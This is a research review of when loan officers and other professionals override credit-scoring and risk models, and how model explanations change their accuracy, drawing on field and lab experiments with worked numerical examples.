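A credit officer who checks a reason against the applicant's file can find mistakes, such as a paid debt counted as outstanding. Checking it against her own experience is less reliable, because a surprising reason may mean either that the model is wrong or that it has picked up a pattern she doesn't know about. If she ignores every surprising reason, she saves time but misses both the model's errors and the patterns she could have learned from it.

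Credit analysts may find many of a model's reasons surprising. In *Explaining Credit Risk Scoring through Feature Contribution Alignment with Expert Risk Analysts* (2021), analysts at Tinubu Square, a company that serves credit insurers, each divided 100 points by importance among the features of a model that assesses companies. All the analysts treated one measure of profitability as irrelevant, but it was the model's most important feature according to SHAP. A measure of solvency, meaning a company's ability to meet its short-term debts, was the only feature that was important both to the analysts and in the model.

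This disagreement does not show which side was right. Analysts usually assess companies that ask for large amounts of credit, so their experience may not match the data behind the model. They also all worked at the same company and may have learned the same rules of thumb. The comparison ranks how important factors are across many companies, but an officer sees the reasons for one applicant, whose main factor may be different.

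Officers seem to judge scores in fairly regular ways. *Managers versus Machines* (Harding and Vasconcelos, 2022) studied managers at a large US commercial bank who could use intuition and experience to adjust a scorecard's risk rating. Machine learning models could replicate the managers' behaviour from standard financial figures and soft information. If officers' habits of judgement are stable, the same kinds of reason will keep seeming wrong to an officer.

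### Taking a reason for a cause

People can easily misread the shares in a feature attribution as causes. For example, "Card utilisation raised this applicant's risk" sounds as though using the card makes the applicant less likely to repay.

In *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a reason of this kind conflicts with what a professional already believes. They ran a field experiment in a European public employment service from October 2019 to June 2020. Counsellors there must judge whether a newly unemployed person is likely to stay out of work for a year or more. A model rated this risk as low, medium or high, and counsellors could keep the rating or replace it.

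All counsellors saw the rating and the underlying score, so the experiment varied only the explanation. At three job centres, 79 counsellors also saw six features chosen by SHAP. For a high-risk rating, these were the six that raised the estimated risk most. At three other centres, 77 counsellors saw no explanation. The researchers later checked which jobseekers had stayed unemployed.

Wan and colleagues looked for a feature that the model and the counsellors treated differently, and found one in college education. Other things being equal, the model tended to rate college-educated people as higher risk. Counsellors who saw no explanations tended to lower those ratings, which suggests they thought a degree made long-term unemployment less likely.

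The main analysis covers 5,728 cases that the model rated high risk. When college education was not among the six features, counsellors with explanations were 3.5 percentage points less accurate than those without. When it was, they were 13.9 points less accurate than counsellors without explanations in comparable cases.

Most of the extra loss came from cases where counsellors changed the rating. Without explanations, final assessments were about 43 points less accurate when counsellors changed a high-risk rating than when they kept it. The difference was only 16 points in cases where college education would have been on the list, so counsellors were right more often when they disagreed with the model about these people than when they disagreed with it about others. Among counsellors who saw college education on the list, the difference grew to about 28 points.

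When college education was on the list and counsellors kept the rating, they were also more confident than counsellors without explanations, by about 0.17 points on a five-point scale. The gain disappeared when they changed the rating.

Wan and colleagues think the counsellors took the explanation to mean that a degree causes long-term unemployment, disbelieved it, and were then distracted from other relevant facts. This fits the results, but the researchers did not ask the counsellors how they understood the list or measure what they looked at. They also assigned explanations by job centre, and with only six centres, differences between centres could account for part of the effect.

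A similar clash could easily arise in lending. In the German credit data, having no checking account lowered the estimated risk. An officer who reads this as "people repay because they have no account" would be right to reject the claim, but the score could still be accurate. Her objection would then be a poor guide to whether to override the recommendation.

### Learning from the reasons

An officer who sees explanations every day may also begin to judge applicants differently when no explanation is shown. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) tested for this effect in two experiments, one with lay participants and one with real estate experts. Both compared people who saw only a prediction with people who also saw an explanation.

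In the lay experiment, 607 people played an investment game online. Each participant received 10 units of money, saw ten traits of a borrower, such as patience and competitiveness, and chose whether to keep the money or invest it. Those who invested received 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing if the borrower did not. The borrowers were real people who had made their choices in an earlier study.

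Participants first made decisions about ten borrowers without help. They then made twenty decisions with a model's prediction of whether the borrower would repay, and in half of the conditions they also saw a LIME explanation. Finally, they decided again about the first ten borrowers without help. Nobody told them that they had seen these borrowers before, and they received no feedback between decisions.

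While the explanations were on the screen, participants weighted the traits more as the model did. They gave 240 percent more weight to competitiveness and 95 percent more to patience, the two traits that mattered most in the explanations. They gave 45 percent less weight to agreeableness, the trait they had favoured most, which hardly affected the predictions. They also seem to have relied on the explanations partly in place of the prediction, giving the prediction 27 percent less weight even though they expected it to be about as accurate as the other group did.

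Only some of these changes lasted after participants stopped seeing explanations. They still gave competitiveness 149 percent more weight than at the start, and patience 59 percent more, but they went back to relying on agreeableness. They had already believed that competitive borrowers were less likely to repay and patient ones more likely, so they kept the changes that fit these beliefs. Predictions without explanations caused no significant lasting change.

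| Accuracy of investment decisions | Before, no help | With help | Afterwards, no help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Prediction and explanation | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

Participants who saw explanations were less accurate than the others because they reacted too strongly to competitiveness. When the model predicted that one of the most competitive borrowers would repay, these participants overrode it 46.5 percent of the time. Participants who saw only the prediction did so 21.2 percent of the time and made far better decisions about these borrowers. The prediction already accounted for competitiveness, but participants who saw it listed as a negative reason seem to have counted it again.

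Lay participants in an unfamiliar game might be unusually easy to influence, so the second experiment used 153 experts from the German real estate industry. They estimated the asking price per square metre of real apartments that differed in city, whether they had a balcony, and the share of Green Party voters in the district. Before and after the main task, the experts stated how many euros each feature added to or subtracted from the price. During that task, some worked alone, some saw a model's price prediction, and some saw the prediction with SHAP values in euros.

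Experts who saw explanations changed their stated beliefs by an average of €299, compared with €166 for those who worked alone and €165 for those who saw only predictions. Bauer and colleagues describe the process with a weighted average:

new belief = *a* × old belief + (1 − *a*) × explanation

Seeing explanations shifted an estimated 25 percentage points of weight from the old belief to the explanation. As a rough illustration, an expert who thought a balcony added €200 and saw SHAP values of €600 would revise the estimate to about €300.

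The experts, too, learned more from explanations that agreed with them. Their beliefs moved about 50 percent further towards an explanation that had the same sign as their old belief, for example when they already thought a balcony raised the price and the explanation showed that it did. When experts were highly confident in a belief, a confirming explanation had about three times the influence of a conflicting one. The difference was not statistically significant for beliefs held with low confidence. Better information might therefore have the least effect on the mistaken beliefs that a credit officer holds most confidently.

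The experts also applied what they had learned from the explanations to another market. The explanations concerned apartments in Frankfurt and Cologne, two large western cities where a high Green vote went with higher prices. Bauer and colleagues then asked for the price of an apartment in Chemnitz, a mid-sized eastern city with a very different housing market. For a district with few Green voters, experts who had seen explanations gave an average price of €3,140, compared with €4,752 from those who had worked alone. For a district with many Green voters, they gave €6,092, compared with €5,231. The two groups' estimates did not differ measurably in overall accuracy.

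A credit officer could do something similar if she learned from consumer loans that a short credit history is a bad sign, and then held it against a small business whose owner had recently moved to the country. Unlike the participants in these experiments, she would eventually see outcomes, but only for loans the lender granted. Bauer and colleagues also suggest that explanations could make loan officers less consistent with one another. If each officer mainly absorbs the reasons that fit her existing views, two officers who use the same model could come to disagree more about whom to approve. Neither experiment tested this on lending staff.

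## When do credit officers override a model, and are they right to?

Credit officers often override a model when their employer allows it. Their overrides tend to do best when they have information about the borrower that the model lacks, and worse when they are behind on a target or come from the same place as the borrower. It is less certain whether overrides improve lending results on average, because nobody sees how the recommended loan would have turned out. All the evidence here comes from people who make credit decisions at work. None of the researchers varied the explanation, so their results cannot show whether explanations would have changed the overrides.

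### A slider for 428 suppliers

Many firms lend to other businesses by delivering goods before they are paid. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) describes a field experiment with 428 of these suppliers, which had more than 7,000 customers each on average and all bought credit scores from a company called Credit2B. Credit2B's neural network scored each customer from 0 to 100 on how likely it was to pay on time, and its software used the score to recommend a credit line.

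On 30 November 2018, Credit2B gave a random half of the suppliers a slider that started at the recommended credit line. Staff could move it up or down to "incorporate your expertise and private information". Moving it changed the figure in Credit2B's report, which most suppliers needed to approve a loan. The other suppliers still saw a fixed number, though their staff could sometimes lend a different amount within limits set by company rules. The experiment therefore compared more discretion with less, and both groups received the same kind of recommendation.

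Because Credit2B did not save the slider's movements, Costello and colleagues measured overrides by the percentage gap between what a customer owed and the recommended credit line. This gap averaged 62 percent. After the slider was introduced, the gap grew by 18 percent more among suppliers that had the slider than among those without it. The suppliers with the slider cut many credit lines slightly and raised a smaller number by a lot, moving some credit from the safest customers to customers with lower scores. They did not lend more in total.

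To test whether these choices were good, the researchers fixed each supplier's mix of customers as of December and tracked those customers' payments over the next two months. Late payment fell by 13 percent more at suppliers with the slider. Their customers' debts were also less likely to go to a collection agency, and the customers' average score from Experian, a separate credit bureau, rose by two to three points more on a 100-point scale.

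The slider helped suppliers mainly with private companies that had no account on Facebook, LinkedIn or Twitter. For public companies and private ones that used social media, suppliers did no better with the slider than without it. This suggests that staff add the most when the model has little information about a company.

The slider made payment performance worse among customers that bought from many competing suppliers. But total orders grew by 68 percent more at suppliers with the slider, so staff may have accepted extra risk to win business. If so, an override that looks like a mistake in the default figures could be a sensible commercial decision. The order data are totals for each supplier, so they do not show whether the riskier customers placed the extra orders.

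Two months is a short time to judge lending, and the researchers did not register their customer groups in advance. Trade credit also differs from most loans in being short-term and usually interest-free. Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

### Officers who lent more than the model advised

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied the Chinese small-business lender that brought back officers in 2023 after a period of fully automated decisions. They examined 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The lender assigned applications to officers at random. The officer received the model's report, met the applicant online for about half an hour and then set the final terms. The researchers observed these decisions but did not intervene in them.

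On average, the officers were more generous than the model on all three terms.

| | Model's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |

The model had recommended rejecting 61 percent of these borrowers. The sample contains only approved loans, because privacy rules prevent the lender from keeping records of the people it refuses. The 61 percent figure is therefore not the override rate for all applicants.

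Chen and colleagues estimate that the lender made an average profit of 13,153 yuan per loan on the officers' terms and would have made 12,109 yuan by following the model. But the officers' changes reduced the estimated profit on about 43 percent of loans. The average gain was 0.21 percent of the amount lent, with a standard deviation of 6.2 percent, so a single loan could easily show a large gain or a large loss.

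### Estimating the profit on a loan that nobody made

The officers' profit comes from real payments, but the model's profit is an estimate. The lender's loans are credit lines, from which borrowers draw money as they need it. To estimate what would have happened under the model's terms, Chen and colleagues scaled the borrower's actual drawings and principal repayments by the ratio of the model's credit limit to the officer's, then applied the model's interest rate. They assumed that the borrower would have been just as likely to default.

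In the worked example, the model recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8 percent, and the officer allowed 200,000 yuan at 13.8 percent. The borrower drew 100,000 yuan, and the lender made 5,933 yuan. The model's limit was half the officer's, so the calculation assumes that under it the borrower would have drawn 50,000 yuan, for a profit of 3,491 yuan. The officer's estimated gain is therefore 2,442 yuan, or 2.44 percent of the amount drawn.

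But the model's limit would also have allowed the borrower to draw 100,000 yuan. At the model's higher rate, that loan would have doubled the estimated profit to 6,982 yuan, and the officer's decision would have cost the lender 1,049 yuan. Whether this override was a success therefore depends on how much we assume the borrower would have drawn.

Chen and colleagues defend their assumption by showing that the amount borrowers draw rises by about 0.9 yuan for each extra yuan of credit limit. That does not show what a particular borrower would do with a lower limit, because officers may give higher limits to people who want to borrow more. When they assumed instead that people would have drawn the same amount, capped at the model's limit, six of the twelve factors they had linked to better or worse overrides remained statistically significant. They did not report the average gain under this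 second assumption.

In a discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Liu most strongly criticized the assumption that changing a loan's terms doesn't change whether the borrower defaults. Suppose an officer doubles a loan of 100,000 yuan, the borrower cannot repay the larger debt, and the lender loses 40,000 yuan. The calculation assumes that the borrower would also have defaulted on the smaller loan and that the lender would have lost 20,000 yuan, so it puts the cost of the override at 20,000 yuan. If the borrower would instead have repaid the smaller loan, earning the lender 8,000 yuan, the override actually cost 48,000 yuan. The calculation can also make an override look worse than it was, because some borrowers who repaid might have defaulted at the model's higher interest rate.

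As a check, Chen and colleagues left out the 16 percent of loans whose borrowers fell at least ten days behind, and their main conclusions held. The excluded loans included those on which an officer's generosity would have done the most harm. Liu proposed estimating how the risk of late payment varies with a loan's amount, rate and length, and then predicting that risk under the model's terms.

The estimate is least informative for the 61 percent of loans that the model would have rejected. The researchers assume that the lender would instead have lent the money to other people at the previous month's average rate, but they still base the repayments on the original borrower. The calculation therefore leaves out the extra risk that led the model to recommend rejection, so it cannot show whether the officer was right to approve.

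How the lender recovers its money also matters. Its collectors may contact a borrower's relatives and business associates, China has no personal bankruptcy, and the lender rarely loses the principal. The same generosity could cost far more at a lender that recovers less after a default.

### Which overrides did better

The study provides better evidence about differences between overrides than about their average value. An error in the estimated profit would distort these differences only if it were larger for some kinds of loan than for others. Chen and colleagues think such an uneven error is unlikely, but Liu thinks it could affect the results.

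The researchers measured soft information using the comments in which officers justified their decisions. Research assistants sorted 2,000 comments by topic, and a language model classified the rest. One officer, for example, wrote that a client's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. The table shows how much higher or lower the estimated gain was on loans with each characteristic, in percentage points of the amount lent.

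| Characteristic | Share of loans | All of 2024 | January to June | July to December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long comment | 25% | +0.37 | +0.26 | +0.48 |
| Comment on business prospects | 14% | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.47 |
| Comment on family support | 13% | +0.46 | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Comment explaining a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15% | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Referral by a client or acquaintance | 34% | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.15 |
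| Officer and borrower from the same province | 5% | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| Application from a remote region | 13% | −0.60 | −0.88 | −0.20 |
| Officer behind on approvals that day | 41% | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | 38% | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer requested documents the model had processed | 18% | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Decision at a peak hour | 26% | −0.23 | 0.00 | −0.60 |
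| Decision near a public holiday | 5% | −0.39 | −0.22 | −0.85 |

All five signs of soft information, which resemble the bakery owner's school contract, were associated with better overrides over the year. However, the comments come only from approved loans, so they mostly record good news and leave out cases where an officer heard something worrying and refused the applicant. Liu expects this gap to make soft information look more valuable than it is.

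Officers did worse with borrowers from their own province, which fits favouritism better than local knowledge. They also did worse when they had approved fewer loans that day than their colleagues typically had by the same time the week before. Approvals counted towards officers' targets, and a large screen in the meeting room showed each officer's progress. In remote regions, officers may have made fewer visits to check on the staff who prepared the applications.

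On 1 July 2024, the lender began giving equal weight to the number of loans officers approved and the default rate of their loans over the previous 12 months when it evaluated them. Until then, its evaluations had not explicitly considered loan quality. In the second half of the year, comments on business prospects and family support were associated with larger gains, and the losses from provincial ties and remote regions shrank, but the losses linked to pressure, loans elsewhere and peak hours grew. An officer held accountable for defaults has more reason to look into a borrower's circumstances, but may also trust her own judgement too much.

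The new rule may not explain all of this. There was no comparison group, and at about the same time the lender separated the department that approves loans from the one that brings in applicants. That change alone could have reduced the pressure to approve weak applications.

### Is it algorithm aversion?

Chen and colleagues attribute some of the poor overrides to algorithm aversion, a tendency to avoid an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results. One officer at the lender told them, "we have better judgement than the model". They inferred aversion from two of the characteristics in the table, the borrower's loans elsewhere and the officer's request for documents that the model had already processed, and did not measure the officers' trust.

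Both findings have other explanations. Borrowers with several loans may be harder for people to assess, and an officer may ask for a bank statement because she suspects a mistake in the data. The effect of document requests was no longer statistically significant once the researchers considered all twelve characteristics together. The evidence on fatigue is also indirect, since it is based on the hour and date of the decision.

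The twelve characteristics, together with differences between months, industries and officers, explain only about 3 percent of the variation in the estimated gain. A lender could use them to look for patterns across thousands of overrides, but they would be of little help in judging a particular one.

Harding and Vasconcelos cite a study by Carter and Hersh at another large bank, where most managers did not change their beliefs after seeing insights from an algorithm. The managers may have been averse to algorithms, or they may have had good reasons for their beliefs.

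### Human checks at LendingClub

At LendingClub, a large US lending platform, an algorithm assigned interest rates and staff then verified some borrowers. *Second Opinions*, a conference poster (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026), uses data from 2007 to 2020 to compare verified and unverified borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles. It treats the staff's change to the interest rate as the human intervention, so it measures overrides of the rate rather than of the decision to lend.

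Verified borrowers paid significantly higher rates, and the part of the rate set by human reviewers helped predict default beyond the part set by the algorithm. The reviewers may have picked up risks that the algorithm missed, or the higher rates may have caused defaults by making loans harder to repay. Woo and colleagues used a 2016 shock to LendingClub's funding to separate these explanations, and concluded that the reviewers had mainly picked up missed risks.

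This conclusion depends on how LendingClub chose which borrowers to verify. The researchers say that it selected some at random, even when they did not need a review. If it also selected borrowers because something outside their recorded profile looked risky, verified borrowers would pay more and default more even if the reviewers had no special insight.

Reviewers can raise an interest rate too much even when they have good information. In the theoretical model Woo and colleagues use to explain their results, reviewers raise rates partly because of what they notice about a borrower and partly as a precaution. A reviewer might correctly identify the riskier of two borrowers and still charge both too much.

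### Why a contest between human and machine does not settle the question

The strongest result in favour of algorithms comes from a randomised experiment on car loans. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compared loans underwritten by an algorithm with loans underwritten by people. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2 percent more profit and had 6.8 percent lower default rates. The experiment varied who underwrote the loan, so it did not test overrides of a recommendation.

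Underwriters performed about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky or complex ones. The gap was also wider where underwriters' interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's. Chen and colleagues say underwriters had an incentive to set prices too low to win business. *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* had also found that a machine used hard information better than officers did.

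An officer who is less accurate than the model may still improve its decisions. Suppose both judge 1,000 applications separately, and the model makes 100 mistakes while the officer makes 150.

| | Officer right | Officer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 790 | 110 |
| Model wrong | 60 | 40 |

The officer and the model disagree about 170 applications. If she overrides the model every time they disagree, the total is her own 150 mistakes. If she overrides it only 40 times, when she has learned something new about the applicant, and is right in 30 of those cases, the total falls from the model's 100 mistakes to 80. A second officer might also make 150 mistakes alone but repeat all 100 of the model's. She could not correct any of them, even though she is as accurate as the first officer when deciding alone.

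Officers need to be able to tell which disagreements with the model to act on. Costello and colleagues found that extra discretion helped when little public information existed about a business. The car loan experiment suggests more caution about overriding when a loan is risky or complex and the officer has no new facts. Lenders that send officers only borderline applications may be giving them many such cases.

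### Adjustments that a computer can predict

A lender might try to get the benefit of overrides without the person who makes them. Harding and Vasconcelos tested part of this idea on the US bank managers who could adjust a scorecard's ratings. Their data covered 37,449 ratings of business customers on a scale from 1 to 15, where 15 is the riskiest. Of the ratings that started at 9, managers left 7,671 unchanged, raised 3,133 by one or two steps and lowered 1,304 by one or two.

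The bank judged these managers on how much risk it took, and separate loan officers on how much business they brought in. That may be why the managers mostly made ratings more cautious. At the Chinese lender, where approvals counted towards targets, officers mostly lent more than the model recommended. The two lenders differ in many other ways, but the comparison is a reason to check officers' incentives before assuming they override the model because they have better information.

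A machine learning model correctly predicted the managers' final rating in almost 96 percent of cases, including both ratings they changed and ratings they left alone, compared with 24 percent for always guessing the most common rating. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 percent when the researchers removed categorical and qualitative information, such as grades for the quality of a firm's management. The managers also became more predictable, with accuracy rising from 91.2 percent in 2010 to 96.4 percent in 2018.

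The test may make the managers look easier to replace than they are. The 37,449 ratings belonged to only 4,414 customers, some of whom had more than 50 each. If the same customers appeared in both the training data and the test data, the model could have succeeded partly by matching them to their earlier ratings.

Predictable adjustments can also be right or wrong. If managers always raise the risk rating in an industry whose risk the scorecard underestimates, the bank could add their rule to the scorecard. If they share a prejudice about that industry, a model that imitates them will repeat it. Harding and Vasconcelos did not test whether the adjustments were right, and their data contained only 359 defaults.

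### When a score changes decisions before anyone sees it

A model's score can also affect a decision without any record showing that it did. Paravisini and Schoar (2013), in *The Information and Agency Effects of Scores*, studied credit committees at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that makes small loans to very small businesses. Each committee consisted of the loan officer who had visited the applicant, the branch manager and one or two other credit specialists. It could approve or reject an application, send it to a regional manager, or ask the officer to collect more information.

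The bank had built a score that estimated the probability of default from facts already in the application. The score came without advice to approve or reject, so the researchers could not measure overrides in the strict sense. At eight branches, research assistants randomly assigned each application to one of three procedures as the committee began to discuss it: the committee saw no score, saw the score at the start, or made an interim decision before seeing the score and could then revise it.

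Without scores, committees reached a decision on 89 percent of applications. Scores raised that share by 4.6 percentage points. Committees referred fewer cases to regional managers and were less likely to send officers out for more information. They also spent about 45 seconds longer on each application, up from an average of 4.7 minutes, and most of the extra time went to the cases that took longest. Average loan size and default rates did not measurably change.

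In the interim decisions, made before the score appeared, committees that knew they were about to see a score were 3.9 points more likely to reach a decision than those that would never see one, although both had the same information. The difference rose to 5.2 points after the score appeared, so about 75 percent of the effect came before anyone on the committee had seen it.

Paravisini and Schoar think that the score worked mainly as a check on the loan officer. She knows more about the applicant than her colleagues do, and may give them a vague or overly cautious account. If she expects them to see an independent estimate, she has a reason to be more precise. Another possible reason is that a committee decides more readily when it knows it can change its mind a few minutes later.

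Under either explanation, the result is a problem for experiments that measure reliance by comparing people's decisions before and after they see the advice. At BancaMia, officers' first decisions had already changed because they expected to see the score. To measure the model's full effect, researchers also need a comparison group that does not expect to see its output.

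## Do explanations change which recommendations officers override?

Two field experiments have varied the explanations that working credit officers saw, and in both the effect depended on how much data officers had about each applicant. When the file was large, seeing the model's reasons improved the joint decisions of officer and model. When the file was small, the reasons did not help, and in one experiment they reduced the benefit of combining the two. In that experiment, according to Tian Lu, who worked on both, the reasons changed which recommendations officers overrode but barely changed how often they overrode them.

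### How the experiments worked

In *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), officers evaluated loan applications under four conditions, with either limited or rich information about the applicant and with or without the algorithm's reasons. Lu told ASU News that these reasons were the key signals the algorithm highlighted for each case. The article's introduction describes officers who were "encouraged" to question the AI, but the researchers varied whether officers could see the reasons.

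According to *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, Lu's summary of his research, each officer first made a decision alone, then received the recommendation, and then made a final decision. As at BancaMia, expecting to see the algorithm's output may already have influenced the first decision.

Lu and Zhang ran the other experiment, *1 + 1 > 2?* (2025), in two stages at a large Asian microloan company. They varied how much information officers had, whether officers worked with the model, and whether they saw an explanation. According to the W. P. Carey News article *Better together*, from Lu's business school, the company is in China, and the smaller of the two files had 12 items that lenders commonly use, such as income, home ownership, the ratio of the loan to income, and payment history with other microlenders. The larger file added 60 more, many of which most loan officers never see. They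 included purchases of alcohol, tobacco and caffeine, spending on online gaming cards, phone use, and how often the applicant visited malls, cinemas or hospitals.

In *The Power of Disagreement*, the joint decisions were better than those of either the officers or the algorithm alone. The published abstract reports only that the size of this benefit varied across the four conditions. According to Lu's summary, showing the reasons reduced the benefit when information was limited and increased it when information was rich. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, officers improved on the model only when they had both the large file and an explanation.

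### What happened to default rates

W. P. Carey News also reports default rates. Lu's publication list, *Research Paper Map*, links the article to *1 + 1 > 2?*, so these rates do not describe the other experiment.

| Who decided | Information | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| The company before it introduced AI | Not specified | 12.8% |
| Officers alone | Large file | 10.6% |
| Model alone | Large file | 5.2% |
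| Officers with the model and an explanation | Large file | 3.1% |

These second-hand figures are best treated as approximate. The article gives the improvement from 10.6 to 3.1 percent as 7.3 points instead of 7.5, and the total for a file of 12 plus 60 items as 70 instead of 72.

Most of the improvement came from the model. On the large file, the default rate was 5.4 points lower with the model alone than with officers alone. Adding officers and explanations to the model lowered the rate by another 2.1 points.

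The comparison adds an officer and an explanation at the same time, so we can't credit the explanation with all of those 2.1 points. To isolate its effect, we need the default rate for officers who had the large file and the recommendation but no reasons, which the article doesn't report. According to the abstract, officers in that position could not add value to the model's decisions, which suggests a rate close to 5.2 percent. But researchers may not count a small improvement if it is too uncertain. If the true rate was 4.5 percent, for example, the explanation would account for 1.4 points.

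For the small file, the article reports that the default rate was 2.5 percent lower when officers received an AI explanation than when they had only the 12 items. This comparison has a similar problem, because the officers with only the 12 items seem to have had no recommendation either. The model's recommendation could therefore account for the whole difference.

Neither abstract gives the number of officers or loans, so it is hard to judge how precise the results are. Suppose the model alone and the officers with explanations each approved 500 loans. Default rates of 5.2 and 3.1 percent would mean 26 defaults against about 16, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. The difference would be statistically significant by the usual test at roughly 700 loans per group, or more if a few officers handled many loans each. Lu and Zhang report that the reduction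 was significant. For the other experiment, in *The Power of Disagreement*, the journal provides an online appendix and replication files, so other researchers can examine the data.

### Which mistakes officers corrected

An officer can lower the default rate just by rejecting more applicants, including many who would have repaid. Lu and Zhang also found that predictions became more accurate, which suggests that their officers did more than become stricter.

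*The Power of Disagreement* counted correct approvals and correct rejections. According to Lu, working together reduced wrong rejections without significantly increasing wrong approvals. Judging whether a rejection was correct requires knowing whether the applicant would have repaid, and the abstract does not explain how the researchers determined this.

The two experiments may have found different kinds of improvement. Suppose a model approves 500 people, of whom 26 default, and officers then approve 20 good borrowers the model would have refused. The default rate falls only from 5.2 to 5.0 percent. To reach 3.1 percent this way, officers would have to add about 340 good borrowers and no bad ones. So the officers in *1 + 1 > 2?* probably also turned away some applicants who would have defaulted.

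The same arithmetic may explain why the papers seem to conflict. One reports that officers and the algorithm together outperformed either alone, though the benefit varied by condition. The other reports that officers improved on the model only when they had rich information and explanations. Correcting wrong rejections adds to the first paper's measure of success but hardly changes a default rate.

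### The same number of overrides, better chosen

For approve-or-reject decisions, we can write the benefit of overrides as a short formula. Let *d* be the share of recommendations that officers override and *q* the share of those overrides that are right. Compared with always following the model, accuracy changes by

*d*(2*q* − 1)

An officer who overrides 40 of 1,000 recommendations and is right half the time doesn't change overall accuracy. If seeing the reasons raises the share of correct overrides to 70 percent, the same 40 overrides correct 28 errors and introduce 12, so accuracy improves by 1.6 percentage points.

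Lu described this pattern to ASU News. The algorithm was already highly accurate, so following it was usually sensible, and the gains came from the fairly few cases in which officers corrected its mistakes. When officers could see the reasons for its recommendations, they overrode it more selectively and effectively.

Disagreement had a sizable but nonlinear effect on collaborative value, and Lu says too much of it made decisions worse. The formula suggests why. In an invented example, the model makes 100 errors on 1,000 applications, and an officer first overrides the recommendations she doubts most. Those overrides are mostly right, but she has less reason for each one after that.

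| Total overrides | Right among the latest 20 | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | 100 |
| 20 | 16 | 88 |
| 40 | 12 | 84 |
| 60 | 8 | 88 |
| 80 | 4 | 100 |

The officer does best if she stops at 40. By 80, she has cancelled all her earlier gains.

Part of the finding about disagreement is true by definition, because joint decisions can't improve on the algorithm's if officers never override it. The nonlinear pattern is more informative, but the researchers did not set how often officers disagreed. Officers who disagreed often may have been less skilled or had harder applications, so the pattern does not show what would happen if a lender told its staff to disagree more.

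Wang, Zhang and Lu also found that officers disagreed with the algorithm more when they reached decisions in a different way from it, but collaborative value did not rise. If extra overrides leave accuracy unchanged, about half of them must be wrong. An officer who gives income more weight than the model does will often reach a different answer, but that difference is not evidence that she is right.

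This fits the study by Wan and colleagues, in which employment counsellors became less accurate when an explanation included a factor they probably interpreted differently from how the model used it. Officers in the lending experiment did better when they responded to a conflict among the model's reasons.

### When the model's reasons contradict each other

*The Power of Disagreement* calls this conflict "algorithm self-contradiction". As Lu describes it, the factors the algorithm highlights appear inconsistent with one another, or its signals do not seem to fit the case. Officers were more likely to override recommendations with this conflict, and those overrides were much more likely to improve the decision.

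In an invented example, a model recommends refusing a loan to a food-stall owner. Its list of reasons counts late payments to another microlender against her and the absence of any earlier microloan in her favour. These reasons conflict, because she can't have been late repaying a loan she never had. The officer checks the file and finds that the late payments belong to someone with a similar name. Without the list, the officer would see only "reject" and would have to spot the conflict among 72 items.

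A milder contradiction occurs when all the reasons are true but some raise the estimated risk and others lower it. Suppose two applicants each have an estimated default risk of 40 percent, compared with 20 percent for the baseline applicant. The table shows how much three factors contribute to each applicant's log-odds of default.

| | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 3 | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
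| First applicant | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +1.0 |
| Second applicant | +2.0 | −1.5 | +0.5 | +1.0 |

One simple measure of contradiction is the proportion of the contributions that cancels out:

1 − |sum of the contributions| / sum of their absolute sizes

The first applicant scores 0 because every factor raises the risk. The second scores 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. This measure is only an illustration, and Wang, Zhang and Lu may have calculated self-contradiction differently.

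If 40 percent of applicants like each of the two applicants default, the contradiction is no reason to give the second one a closer look. It becomes useful if the model is less reliable for people with unusual combinations of traits, perhaps because its training data included few of them. It could also be useful if officers see only "approve" or "reject", because strong reasons on both sides often mean that the decision was close. In that case, showing officers the estimated probability might help them just as much.

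Correlated inputs can also create a contradiction. A model with two similar measures of debt may give one a positive weight and the other a negative weight, because the second corrects the first. The reasons would then look inconsistent even though the score was sound.

The explanations do seem to have contributed to officers' overrides of self-contradictory recommendations, since Lu says that seeing the reasons made officers better at detecting these cases. But if officers who did not see the reasons also overrode these recommendations unusually often, puzzling applicants may have prompted some of the overrides.

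### Why the amount of information might matter

Lu and Zhang explain the combined effect of information and explanations with dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Lu told W. P. Carey News that people tend to think more deeply about a challenging task, and often look for a role model when they do. The large file made the task challenging, and the explanation took the place of a role model.

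In support of this account, Lu and Zhang found that officers connected newly displayed features with overlooked ones and could correct the model's mistakes. For example, an officer might see frequent hospital visits among the reasons for rejecting an applicant, then notice from the phone and income data that the applicant works at a hospital. Making such connections takes more thought than reading a list of reasons.

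Explanations may simply help officers decide where to look. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) models an algorithm that helps people by showing them a selected subset of features. Suppose an officer has time to check ten randomly chosen items in a file, and one item in the file would expose the model's mistake. Her chance of finding it is 83 percent if the file has 12 items and 14 percent if it has 72. If the explanation includes that item, she is almost sure to see it in either file, so the explanation helps far more with the larger one.

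Real officers seem to need this kind of help, since those in Miao Liu's study appear to have relied on only a small part of the data available to them. Directing their attention to the right item could therefore improve their decisions without making them think more slowly or deeply.

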